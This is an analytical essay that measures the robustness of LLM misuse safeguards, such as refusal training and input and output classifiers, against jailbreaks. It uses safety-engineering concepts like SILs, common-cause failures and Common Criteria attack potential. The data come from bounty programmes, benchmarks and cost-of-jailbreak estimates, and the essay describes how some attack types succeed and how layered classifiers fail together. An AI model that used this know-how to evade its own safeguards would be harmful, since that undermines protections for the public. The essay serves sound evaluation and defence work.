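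The count of zero failures depends on what counts as a failure. One report seemed to achieve a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) through after the output classifier had flagged the text. They attribute the leak to the deployment and not to the classifiers. That is fair to the classifiers, but a safety function includes everything from the sensor to the valve, so it fails if the valve closes too late. Counting this failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about one per 1,000 hours.

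The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The team then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They tested this version with automated attacks, not with another bounty programme. Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them.

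Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the bounty queries, chosen at random, against different sets of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Queries that drew an answer with at least half the unsafeguarded detail |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unsafeguarded model gave harmful detail on only 16% of the queries, probably because participants had reworded their questions until little of the harmful meaning remained. The other 84% hardly counted as demands. If the full system's 0.5% of failures all fell within that 16%, it failed on about one real demand in 32, or 3%. That is close to the 4.4% from the automated test, although the two tests used different classifiers and different pass marks. Both rates fall in SIL 1. Classifiers that nobody fully defeated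 in thousands of hours therefore let through a few per cent of the individual requests that could have caused a leak.

The second programme, by Cunningham and colleagues, compared four generations of classifier. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as those that got more than five of eight questions answered, and divided the count by the number of queries. The upper bounds below follow from their counts.

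| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Found per million queries | 95% upper bound per million | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 30 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 28 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 18 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 24 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

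The last-generation system uses separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, while the exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request. The cascade saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier. The production-grade system makes the first check even cheaper by reading the model's internal activity, and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the next check. The cost column compares the classifiers with each other, so a value of 3.5 does not mean 3.5% of the cost of running the model.

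The improvement in cost is very large and well supported, but the evidence for improved robustness rests on few events. If the production-grade system were no stronger than the last generation, a split at least as favourable as 1 against 13 would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, given the numbers of queries. For the cascade and the production-grade system, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and showed participants test questions with their marking schemes. The systems guarded different models as well. Better-prepared and better-paid attackers should find more, so these changes probably hide some of the improvement, but nobody can tell how much.

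Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using their free access for something else. A looser filter would have produced a larger denominator and a lower rate. More importantly, the measure is a rate of discovery. A participant who has found a high-risk vulnerability can use it repeatedly, and most of those further queries succeed. Five discoveries per million queries is therefore compatible with a much higher share of queries that leak something, as the replay of the earlier programme shows. It would be a mistake to treat the discovery rate as a probability of failure on demand and claim SIL 4.

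Testers found one vulnerability in the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours of effort, which supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 370 hours. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work. In the first programme, nine reports met a similar pass mark against the prototype, answering more than six of ten questions at half the detail, which is a rate of one per 520 hours. The newer system refuses far less traffic and looks about three times as hard to break, although several of the nine reports may have come from the same idea.

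To turn such a figure into the rate that IEC 61508 uses, a developer must estimate how many hours attackers work in total. If they together worked 100 hours a day on the production-grade system, one vulnerability per 1,736 hours would mean a new one every 17 days. That is about 240 times the maximum rate for SIL 1, if every vulnerability counts as a dangerous failure. The estimate also excludes attackers more skilled than the bounty participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, but none of these is among the five in the table.

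### From small tests to deployment scale

Most developers can run thousands of test queries, but a deployed model may answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses nine times may get an answer on the tenth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If a deployed model receives *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

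1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the formula from the clean test. In practice, a few queries account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have a probability of one in a million and one query has a probability of 10%. The total risk is about 10%, nearly all of it from that one query. A tester who samples each query once will miss it nine times out of ten.

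The method therefore extrapolates from the worst queries. The tester measures the elicitation probability of every query in the sample and fits a line relating the ten highest to the sample size. Extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of queries. With invented figures, if the worst query in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 100, extending the line gives a success rate of one in ten for the worst query in 10,000. So a model that seems safe after 1,000 queries may be clearly unsafe at 10,000.

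To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against up to 90,000 other queries. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors for a safety claim, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

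A factor of ten is also the width of a SIL band, so a forecast that counts as accurate by this measure can still be one level off. The forecast holds only if the deployed model receives the same kind of queries as the test. Jones and colleagues consider attackers who do not adapt. In most of their experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whether a whole answer is useful.

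A classifier that blocks a request before the model sees it will normally block the same text every time, so the elicitation probability of that query is zero and can't be used to fit the line. The method suits refusal training and output classifiers better, because their results vary from one sample to the next. It can show a developer that 1,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence of safety, but it can't give an upper bound on the failure rate against a person who is looking for the query that nobody sampled.

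### How the MLCommons benchmark defines its rate

Results from different developers' red teams are hard to compare, and MLCommons, a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, is trying to supply a common measure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest possible unit of demand, one prompt and one response with no memory of earlier messages. The tester sends a harmful request plainly, then sends it again after applying a known jailbreak technique. The *attack success rate* is the share of altered prompts that draw a response breaking the benchmark's safety rules. The *resilience gap* is the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share of safe responses to the altered ones.

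The first full run tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The results cover eleven attack techniques, because a grading fault forced MLCommons to drop a twelfth. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, and Maple and colleagues do not know whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests or gave answers that the graders misread.

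If 18.65% is treated as a probability of failure on demand, it is too high even for SIL 1. But MLCommons did not design the benchmark's sample to resemble real traffic. It chose requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models, and it used the configuration of each attack that had worked best in earlier trials. The average also doesn't reflect that an attacker would choose the best technique available. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, while four other categories succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The benchmark does not test attackers who adapt or spread a request over several messages.

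Clymer and colleagues use the unsafeguarded model as their baseline. MLCommons instead calculates its resilience gap by comparing the safeguarded model under attack with the same model when it is not under attack. A model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the unsafe rate.

Small numbers affect this benchmark too. The lowest unsafe rate without an attack, 1.56% for violent crime, comes from three responses out of 192. Grading errors are a larger problem. On 859 responses that people had labelled, the automatic graders marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a model that never gave an unsafe answer would then score 37.9%, twice the reported average. The labelled responses, which came from only 15 requests, must have been harder to judge than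 the typical refusal. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the headline figure, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise estimates. They rely instead on comparisons between models graded in the same way, though they concede that the errors may differ between models.

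## Jailbreaks as systematic failures

A jailbreak most resembles a systematic failure, and engineers working under IEC 61508 never calculate a probability for systematic failures. In practice, the standard's limits on failures per demand and per hour apply only to random hardware failures. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a talk by a functional safety consultancy, gives the usual position that engineers can quantify random hardware failures but not systematic ones. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, is nearly as firm. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* quotes its wording: "Systematic safety integrity cannot usually be quantified".

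### Techniques in place of a number

Instead of a probability, IEC 61508 has long tables of techniques and measures, graded by SIL, that cover a product's life from specification to maintenance. One measure is program sequence monitoring, which checks that software runs its steps in the right order and on time. According to the entry reproduced in PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, this measure is highly recommended at all four levels, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. A manufacturer who leaves out a highly recommended measure has to justify the omission in writing.

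A manufacturer who has applied the full set of measures for SIL 3 can claim a *systematic capability* of SC 3, which is a degree of confidence on a four-step scale, not a frequency. A component must meet both the hardware and the systematic requirements, so a pressure transmitter with hardware figures good enough for SIL 3 but a systematic capability of SC 2 can be used only up to SIL 2.

A good development process can support a claim about failures without producing a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that may have no serious fault at all. Let *f* be the probability that it has none, and *q* the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have one. The chance that it survives *n* independent demands is then

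*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If careful development justifies an *f* of 0.9, the chance of survival stays above 90% no matter how many demands arrive. If *f* is zero and *q* is 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is about 0.004%.

Misuse safeguards are close to the second case. Red-teamers found at least one high-risk vulnerability in each of the four classifier systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, so nobody can claim a high probability that a classifier has no faults. Whether a classifier survives attack depends almost entirely on how hard its faults are to find.

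Developers also have no recognised list of techniques for building a safeguard. Sovrano and Masetti explain that IEC 61508 advises against AI from SIL 2 upwards because it can make software harder to predict, understand and test, and harder to show correct against its specification. The measures in the tables are meant to secure those same properties. Nuclear engineers sometimes also derive a number from the development process. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes one method, which estimates a program's failure probability by scaling the quality of its development against that of existing designs. Classifier developers have no comparable stock of older designs with known failure records. They do have red-team counts, whereas plant engineers have no failure rate for systematic faults and rely on an accepted process.

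### How well a jailbreak fits the definition

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a *systematic failure* (2014 entry) as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or similar factors.

A jailbreak has a systematic cause. The training examples may not have covered a certain wording, the written policy may have a gap, or the software around the classifier may have a bug. Developers often can't tell which, because a neural network has no faulty line of code to point to, but a failure can have a definite cause that nobody has diagnosed. Models also don't wear out, so a technique that works on a model in June will work in December if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

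Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends partly on chance, so the same one may work on one try and fail on the next. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) treats a random number generator inside a program like any other outside influence on it. Seen this way, the model is a fixed program that receives a request and a string of random numbers, and its fault is that too many of those strings lead to a harmful answer. For a given request, the share of strings that lead to one stays the same until someone changes the model or its settings.

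If a company runs the same model and classifiers on thousands of servers, a jailbreak that works on one server works on all of them. By contrast, the springs in a plant's thousand valves corrode at different times, so when one breaks, the other 999 valves still work.

The part of the definition about elimination fits jailbreaks less well. Banning a user removes the person who found the jailbreak but leaves the fault in place, and retraining may remove one version of a technique but not similar ones. Safeguards also have random failures, such as a broken server that takes a classifier offline, and engineers can handle those with the usual calculations.

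### The case for a failure rate

Software engineers debated whether probability applies to software failures long before chatbots existed. Many experts held that failure was not a matter of chance, because a program with a fault fails whenever the faulty part runs. An engineer interviewed for *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) replied that the range of possible inputs is so large that failures occur as if at random.

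Schäbe and Braband turn this reply into mathematics. They describe a program as a function *F* that computes each output from all the inputs so far:

*A*ₙ = *F*(*E*ₙ, *E*ₙ₋₁, …, *E*₁).

A program's input history determines whether its output is correct, and in a well-tested program very few histories lead to an incorrect output. If the environment supplies the inputs at random, the program fails at random times even though nothing inside it is random. By a limit theorem, the combined failures from many rare, independent faults then approach a *Poisson process*. Failures in this process arrive at a constant average rate, and the wait for the next one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened.

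The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is an example of systematic failure. It gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults took effect only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. The fault had been in the software from the start, but to an outsider the accidents seemed random.

If failures follow a Poisson process, a record of use without failure can support a claim about the failure rate, which engineers call a *proven-in-use* argument. Part 7 of the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 gives the record needed for each safety integrity level at 95% confidence. The last column converts the hours to years for a single unit.

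| Level | Failure-free demands (low-demand operation) | Failure-free hours (high-demand operation) | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 |

A manufacturer can add up the hours of many units, so a thousand units would reach SIL 1 in about four months. The figures apply the rule of three to the strict end of each band. Schäbe and Braband require only 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which matches the lenient end. Their later paper, Braband and Schäbe, requires 3 million hours for SIL 1 but 300 million for SIL 4, a tenth of IEC's figure. By their estimate, the Therac-25 had roughly 50,000 failure-free hours on the day before the first accident, fewer than any of these requirements.

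Braband and Schäbe propose going beyond proven-in-use records for AI, because such records take too long to collect. They argue that machine learning fits a statistical model to data, so wrong outputs are expected, and the AI should receive a share of the failure rate that the standard allows for random failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) contains a similar proposal for components that learn from data, on the grounds that systematic faults add to a system's real failure rate even though the standard's targets address only random ones. The proposal would give the learned component a numerical target as well, but a much less demanding one than those in IEC 61508.

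According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, engineers have successfully used the statistical approach to assess the software that protects British nuclear power plants. Some of its supporters are unhappy with the IEC's version. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) complain in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the annex with the table gives "sparse and sometimes misleading information", and the IEC is revising it for the third edition.

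Even where the approach is valid, testing can support only modest claims, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and nobody had any prior reason to prefer one failure rate to another, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

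In Anthropic's first bounty programme, participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a qualifying universal jailbreak. If later participants resemble them, the same formula gives a 50% chance of finding one in the next 4,720 hours and a 91% chance in the next 47,200.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Carrone disagrees, arguing that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, that nobody can directly measure how often software will fail, and that engineers must therefore use qualitative analysis. In this general form, the objection is hard to reconcile with the nuclear experience. The conditions that Schäbe and Braband attach to their own theorem provide a stronger objection to failure rates for safeguards.

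| Condition for a constant failure rate | A safeguard under attack |
|---|---|
| The environment triggers faults at random | Attackers search for the faults |
| Each fault is rarely triggered, and faults act independently | An attacker who finds a fault uses it again, and a published technique reaches many attackers at once |
| The triggering process does not change over time | It changes with each refusal, each publication and each new tool |
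| The system restarts after a failure and carries on | The safeguard carries on with the same fault open to the same person |

Restarting a system after a failure is reasonable when the failure is unlikely to recur soon. If a program crashes on a rare input, the operator can restart it and ignore the small chance that the same input soon comes again. But a jailbreaker who has just received a harmful answer will use the same jailbreak for the next question, so the failure is likely to recur.

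The Therac-25 shows that a system's inputs can change even when nobody intends harm. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the keystroke fault, so the machine became more dangerous as they became more skilled. The number of safe treatments in the early months was therefore a poor guide to the safety of later ones. Attackers also improve with practice, but they do so deliberately.

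A failure-free record can also become worthless when the environment changes. The guidance software that failed on Ariane 5 came from Ariane 4, where Schäbe and Braband assume, for the sake of argument, that it never failed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the software received values that Ariane 4 had never produced.

Safeguards also have trouble meeting a simpler requirement, that someone notice every failure. IEC accepts a record of use only if there is an effective system for reporting failures. A Therac-25 overdose at least left an injury that someone could notice. A successful jailbreaker has no reason to report anything, and the classifier that should have flagged the exchange is the part that failed. Some failures will become known through bounties or later investigation. But a developer who counts a year without a detected jailbreak as a year without failure may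 be overlooking jailbreaks the classifier missed.

### A rate with its conditions attached

A failure rate is still valid if it names the group of attackers and the period, and states how much the attackers knew. "The classifier fails once in 1,700 hours" leaves these out, although the rate depends on them as well as on the classifier. A defensible version is a measurement that a reviewer can check: "Bounty participants who attacked the production-grade system, using the techniques they knew at the time, found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours."

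The conditions also determine how long the figure is valid. Schäbe and Braband treat a component as a different one once someone has fixed a bug in it, so the figure applies only to the version the participants attacked. It stops applying when somebody publishes a technique the participants did not have, and it never applied to attackers with more skill or better tools. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built automated attacks that defeated layered classifiers which had withstood human attackers.

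Conditional rates are still useful for comparison. If two versions face similar attackers for a similar time and one yields five times as many vulnerabilities, the developer has good reason to prefer the other. A reviewer can only estimate the rate for untested attackers. That estimate can go into a risk calculation, but the developer should present it as a judgement, not a measured frequency, or should report how much effort a jailbreak takes instead.

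### Layers that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the others. Suppose refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Engineers have long known that multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards can give a badly wrong result. A *common cause failure* disables several supposedly separate protections at once, as when a fire destroys the room that houses them all. Engineers account for this with a *beta factor*, the share of each protection's failures that affects all of them together. IEC (1997) included a method for estimating it in a draft of the standard's sixth part. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of the time, and a tenth of each one's misses are shared by all three.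 The shared misses contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the rest contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007, so the combined miss rate is about 0.011, compared with 0.001 if all misses were independent.

| Share of misses common to all three layers | Requests that pass all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 510 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If the layers share a tenth of their misses, a fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the total only from 0.0107 to 0.0101. The developer would gain far more by finding out what the layers have in common.

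Misuse safeguards have much in common. If the written policy omits a dangerous request, the refusal training and both classifiers will probably all let it through. The developer may also use one language model to write the training examples for all three, or feed the same list of known jailbreaks into each. IEC's overview of techniques likewise warns that, in conventional software, a fault in the common specification can defeat every channel, even if different teams write different programs for each.

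In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 versions written at two universities from a single specification and ran a million tests on them. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict, so programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

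Layers can fail together even if they share no fault. Suppose one harmful request in five is hard to recognise, and each layer misses half of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall, as before. If the layers err independently on the hard requests, all three miss 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025 of the total, which is 25 times the simple product. An attacker who has learned which requests are hard will send only those, and one in eight will get through. A beta factor estimated from ordinary traffic would not predict that rate, because the attacker changes the mix of requests.

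Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine layers without assuming independence. They have in mind AI agents that act in the world, such as a robot that visits hospital rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and rules, another checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each layer guarantees its own property with some probability, provided the layer before it has done its job. If *U*, *O* and *F* stand for the three guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives

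P(*U*, *O* and *F*) = P(*U*) × P(*O* given *U*) × P(*F* given *U* and *O*).

Even if engineers know only the separate probabilities, the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least P(*U*) + P(*O*) + P(*F*) − 2. This lower bound is 97% if each layer's probability is 99%, but it is negative and therefore useless if each is 60%.

The robot in this architecture is safe only if all three layers succeed, because each checks something the others cannot, whereas any one misuse safeguard can stop a harmful request. When layers back each other up, knowing each layer's failure probability separately gives much weaker assurance. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests, the chance that all three miss a request can be anywhere from zero to 10%. Bensalem and colleagues also concentrate on safety and say little about attackers. They list two open problems that an attacker causes: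 conditions that change after deployment, and data in which one run of the agent affects the next.

Their use of conditional probabilities does carry over. In Anthropic's replay of its bounty queries, refusal training let through about 88% of the queries that could draw a detailed harmful answer. The input classifier let through 14% of those, and the output classifier let through 25% of what was left. Multiplying these gives the overall rate of about 3%. The 25% applies only to queries that had already got past the other two safeguards. If the output classifier had missed only 5% in a separate test, on attacks the other two had not filtered, a developer who used that figure would have claimed an overall rate of 0.6%, a fifth of the true one.

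IEC 61508 lets diversity raise systematic capability (SC) by at most one level. Two identical SC 2 transmitters remain at SC 2 as a pair, but the pair can reach SC 3 if they come from different manufacturers and are unlikely to share faults. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a protection layer as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for a common cause failure with any other layer in the claim. Two classifiers that one company trained from the same policy would not pass that test.

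A developer can look for faults shared between safeguards before an attacker does. IEC's overview recommends comparing the channels, since a common cause may not affect them all at once. If the input classifier passes a request and the output classifier blocks the answer, the developer has found a fault in the input classifier while the system still works. A log of these near misses shows where only one layer is blocking requests, but it omits requests that got past every layer.

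## Rating how hard and how serious a jailbreak is

A developer who can't justify a failure rate can still measure how much work a jailbreak takes. Security engineers tried something similar in the 1990s, when they applied reliability theory to break-ins. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) complained that the security levels of their day reflected, at best, how extensive a system's safeguards were, not how well it resisted attack. They suggested measures modeled on reliability, such as the rate of breaches or the chance of completing a mission without one.

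A breach rate is better measured against the effort attackers put in than against hours of operation. A computer that nobody attacks can run for ten years without a breach, while another of the same design may be breached on the first afternoon a competent intruder tries. An engineer would therefore estimate the average effort before a breach, much as a reliability engineer estimates the average time before a failure.

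Some of the same researchers tried this on real intruders. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment, and Olovsson and colleagues (1995) described two experiments on measuring an attacker's effort and reward. The best-known analysis is Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson's *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997). Students attacked a university computer system and recorded their working time. Jonsson and Olovsson divided the process into three phases: learning the system, trying standard attacks and inventing new ones. They expected few breaches in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, the working time between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as it would with a constant failure rate.

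This result supports a constant rate of breaches per hour of attackers' work, but only while attackers are trying techniques they already know. If a safeguard blocks every known technique, attackers have to invent new ones, and the time to the next breach is much harder to predict.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Laboratories use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to evaluate the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. They score the effort an attack requires in points, called its *attack potential*. The current methodology, Common Criteria (2022), requires evaluators to report five factors for each vulnerability they find: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. The points below come from version 3.1 of the methodology, from 2017.

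| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
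| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-made 7; several custom-made items 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points to find the band. The bands correspond to five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the product's developer chooses which level to aim for.

| Points for the attack | Attack potential it requires | Strongest attacker the product resists | Highest level the product can meet |
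|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require the product to resist an attacker with Basic potential, but at AVA_VAN.2 the evaluator also searches the design documents for weaknesses in the product. At either level, the product fails if the evaluator finds even one vulnerability that such an attacker can exploit. The evaluator reports vulnerabilities that are harder to exploit as *residual vulnerabilities*, and the product can still pass. The result therefore depends on the easiest attack the evaluator finds, regardless of how many other attempts fail.

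These levels suit misuse safeguards better than SILs do because they specify an attacker instead of a failure frequency. The requirement that a novice not succeed within a month translates fairly directly into points. A developer can also pass with known jailbreaks still open, as long as using them takes more than the chosen attacker can manage.

### One jailbreak rated twice

In a hypothetical case, a group of experts in several fields needs nearly three months and specialised software to find a universal jailbreak, using only public information about the model. They post it on a forum, where someone with no technical background copies it and gets a harmful answer within minutes.

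| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Using it after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months: 10 | Minutes: 0 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 8 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 22, High | 0, Basic |

If this is the easiest jailbreak, the safeguard meets AVA_VAN.4 the day before publication and fails even AVA_VAN.1 the day after, although neither the model nor the safeguard has changed. The score of 22 is accurate for the first attacker but badly misleading for anyone worried about people who use the jailbreak after it is published. Averaging it with the later score of 0 gives 11, which is accurate in neither case.

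Common Criteria evaluators have to search public sources because published information and tools let a given attacker do more. Their findings go out of date. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the search and the final report. A jailbreak can spread through a forum in much less than 30 days.

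Smartcard evaluators score the two phases separately. Their guidance has one column of points for *identification* (working out the attack and demonstrating it once) and another for *exploitation* (repeating it on another card with the finished instructions). They add the columns into one total, but readers of the report can see both scores. Other industries have adapted the factors too. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, treats access to samples of the device as a separate factor. AI evaluators could write a version for jailbreaks that keeps the two columns separate.

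The two costs matter in different ways. If finding a jailbreak costs *F*, each use costs *U*, and *N* people use it, the average cost per user is

*F*/*N* + *U*.

Suppose finding a jailbreak costs $200,000 (*F*) and using it costs each user $5 (*U*). A single user pays $200,005, while a thousand users pay $205 each on average. The cost of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the public only as long as few people share it.

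Bans count under the opportunity factor. If the developer's bans forced the specialists to work through a hundred accounts, an evaluator might rate their access as difficult. That would add 10 points and raise the total from 22 to 32, which is beyond High. The classifier's measured performance per request would not improve.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four leading models. The researchers started from 67 building blocks, most adapted from techniques that jailbreakers share publicly. These combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

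The researchers tested each attack in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight harmful requests per area and dropped any attack that succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again dropping those that succeeded on fewer than half. The last round used the full set of 72 requests, and FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of them. Automated graders checked whether each answer was compliant, relevant, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

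| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many attempts. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. Both methods succeeded against the same models in the same areas, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

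The $58 is easy to misread. FAR.AI divided its spending on Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, but someone who wants only one jailbreak has to pay for all the failures that come before it. Many of the 63 may also be variants of the same idea, which makes the first one harder to find than the count implies. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for a single attacker who stops at the first success:

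cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before a success × attempts per attack.

The second factor includes a correction for near-duplicates. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries each attack on eight requests and tests the promising ones on up to 103, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. For cyber misuse of Grok 4.5 it is $206, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average of $24. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. These choices changed the prices but not the ranking of the models.

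Biology is an exception for both weak models. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either of them. The expert's attacks produced none for Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The announcement's claim that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58 is therefore wrong. That figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area.

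### What the $14,200 bound means

FAR.AI reports that jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,200 in every area. No attempt succeeded, so the researchers used the rule of three to get an upper bound on the success rate, then calculated what an attacker would pay on average for a success at that rate.

The lower bound of $14,200 is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every area, so it mainly reflects how much FAR.AI searched. A longer search without success would have raised it. The bound also applies to the average cost, and many attackers would pay less than that. If every attack has the same small chance of success, about 63% of attackers succeed before spending the average amount. The bound is also less than half the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice, so even the best result on the leaderboard doesn't show that this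 novice would fail.

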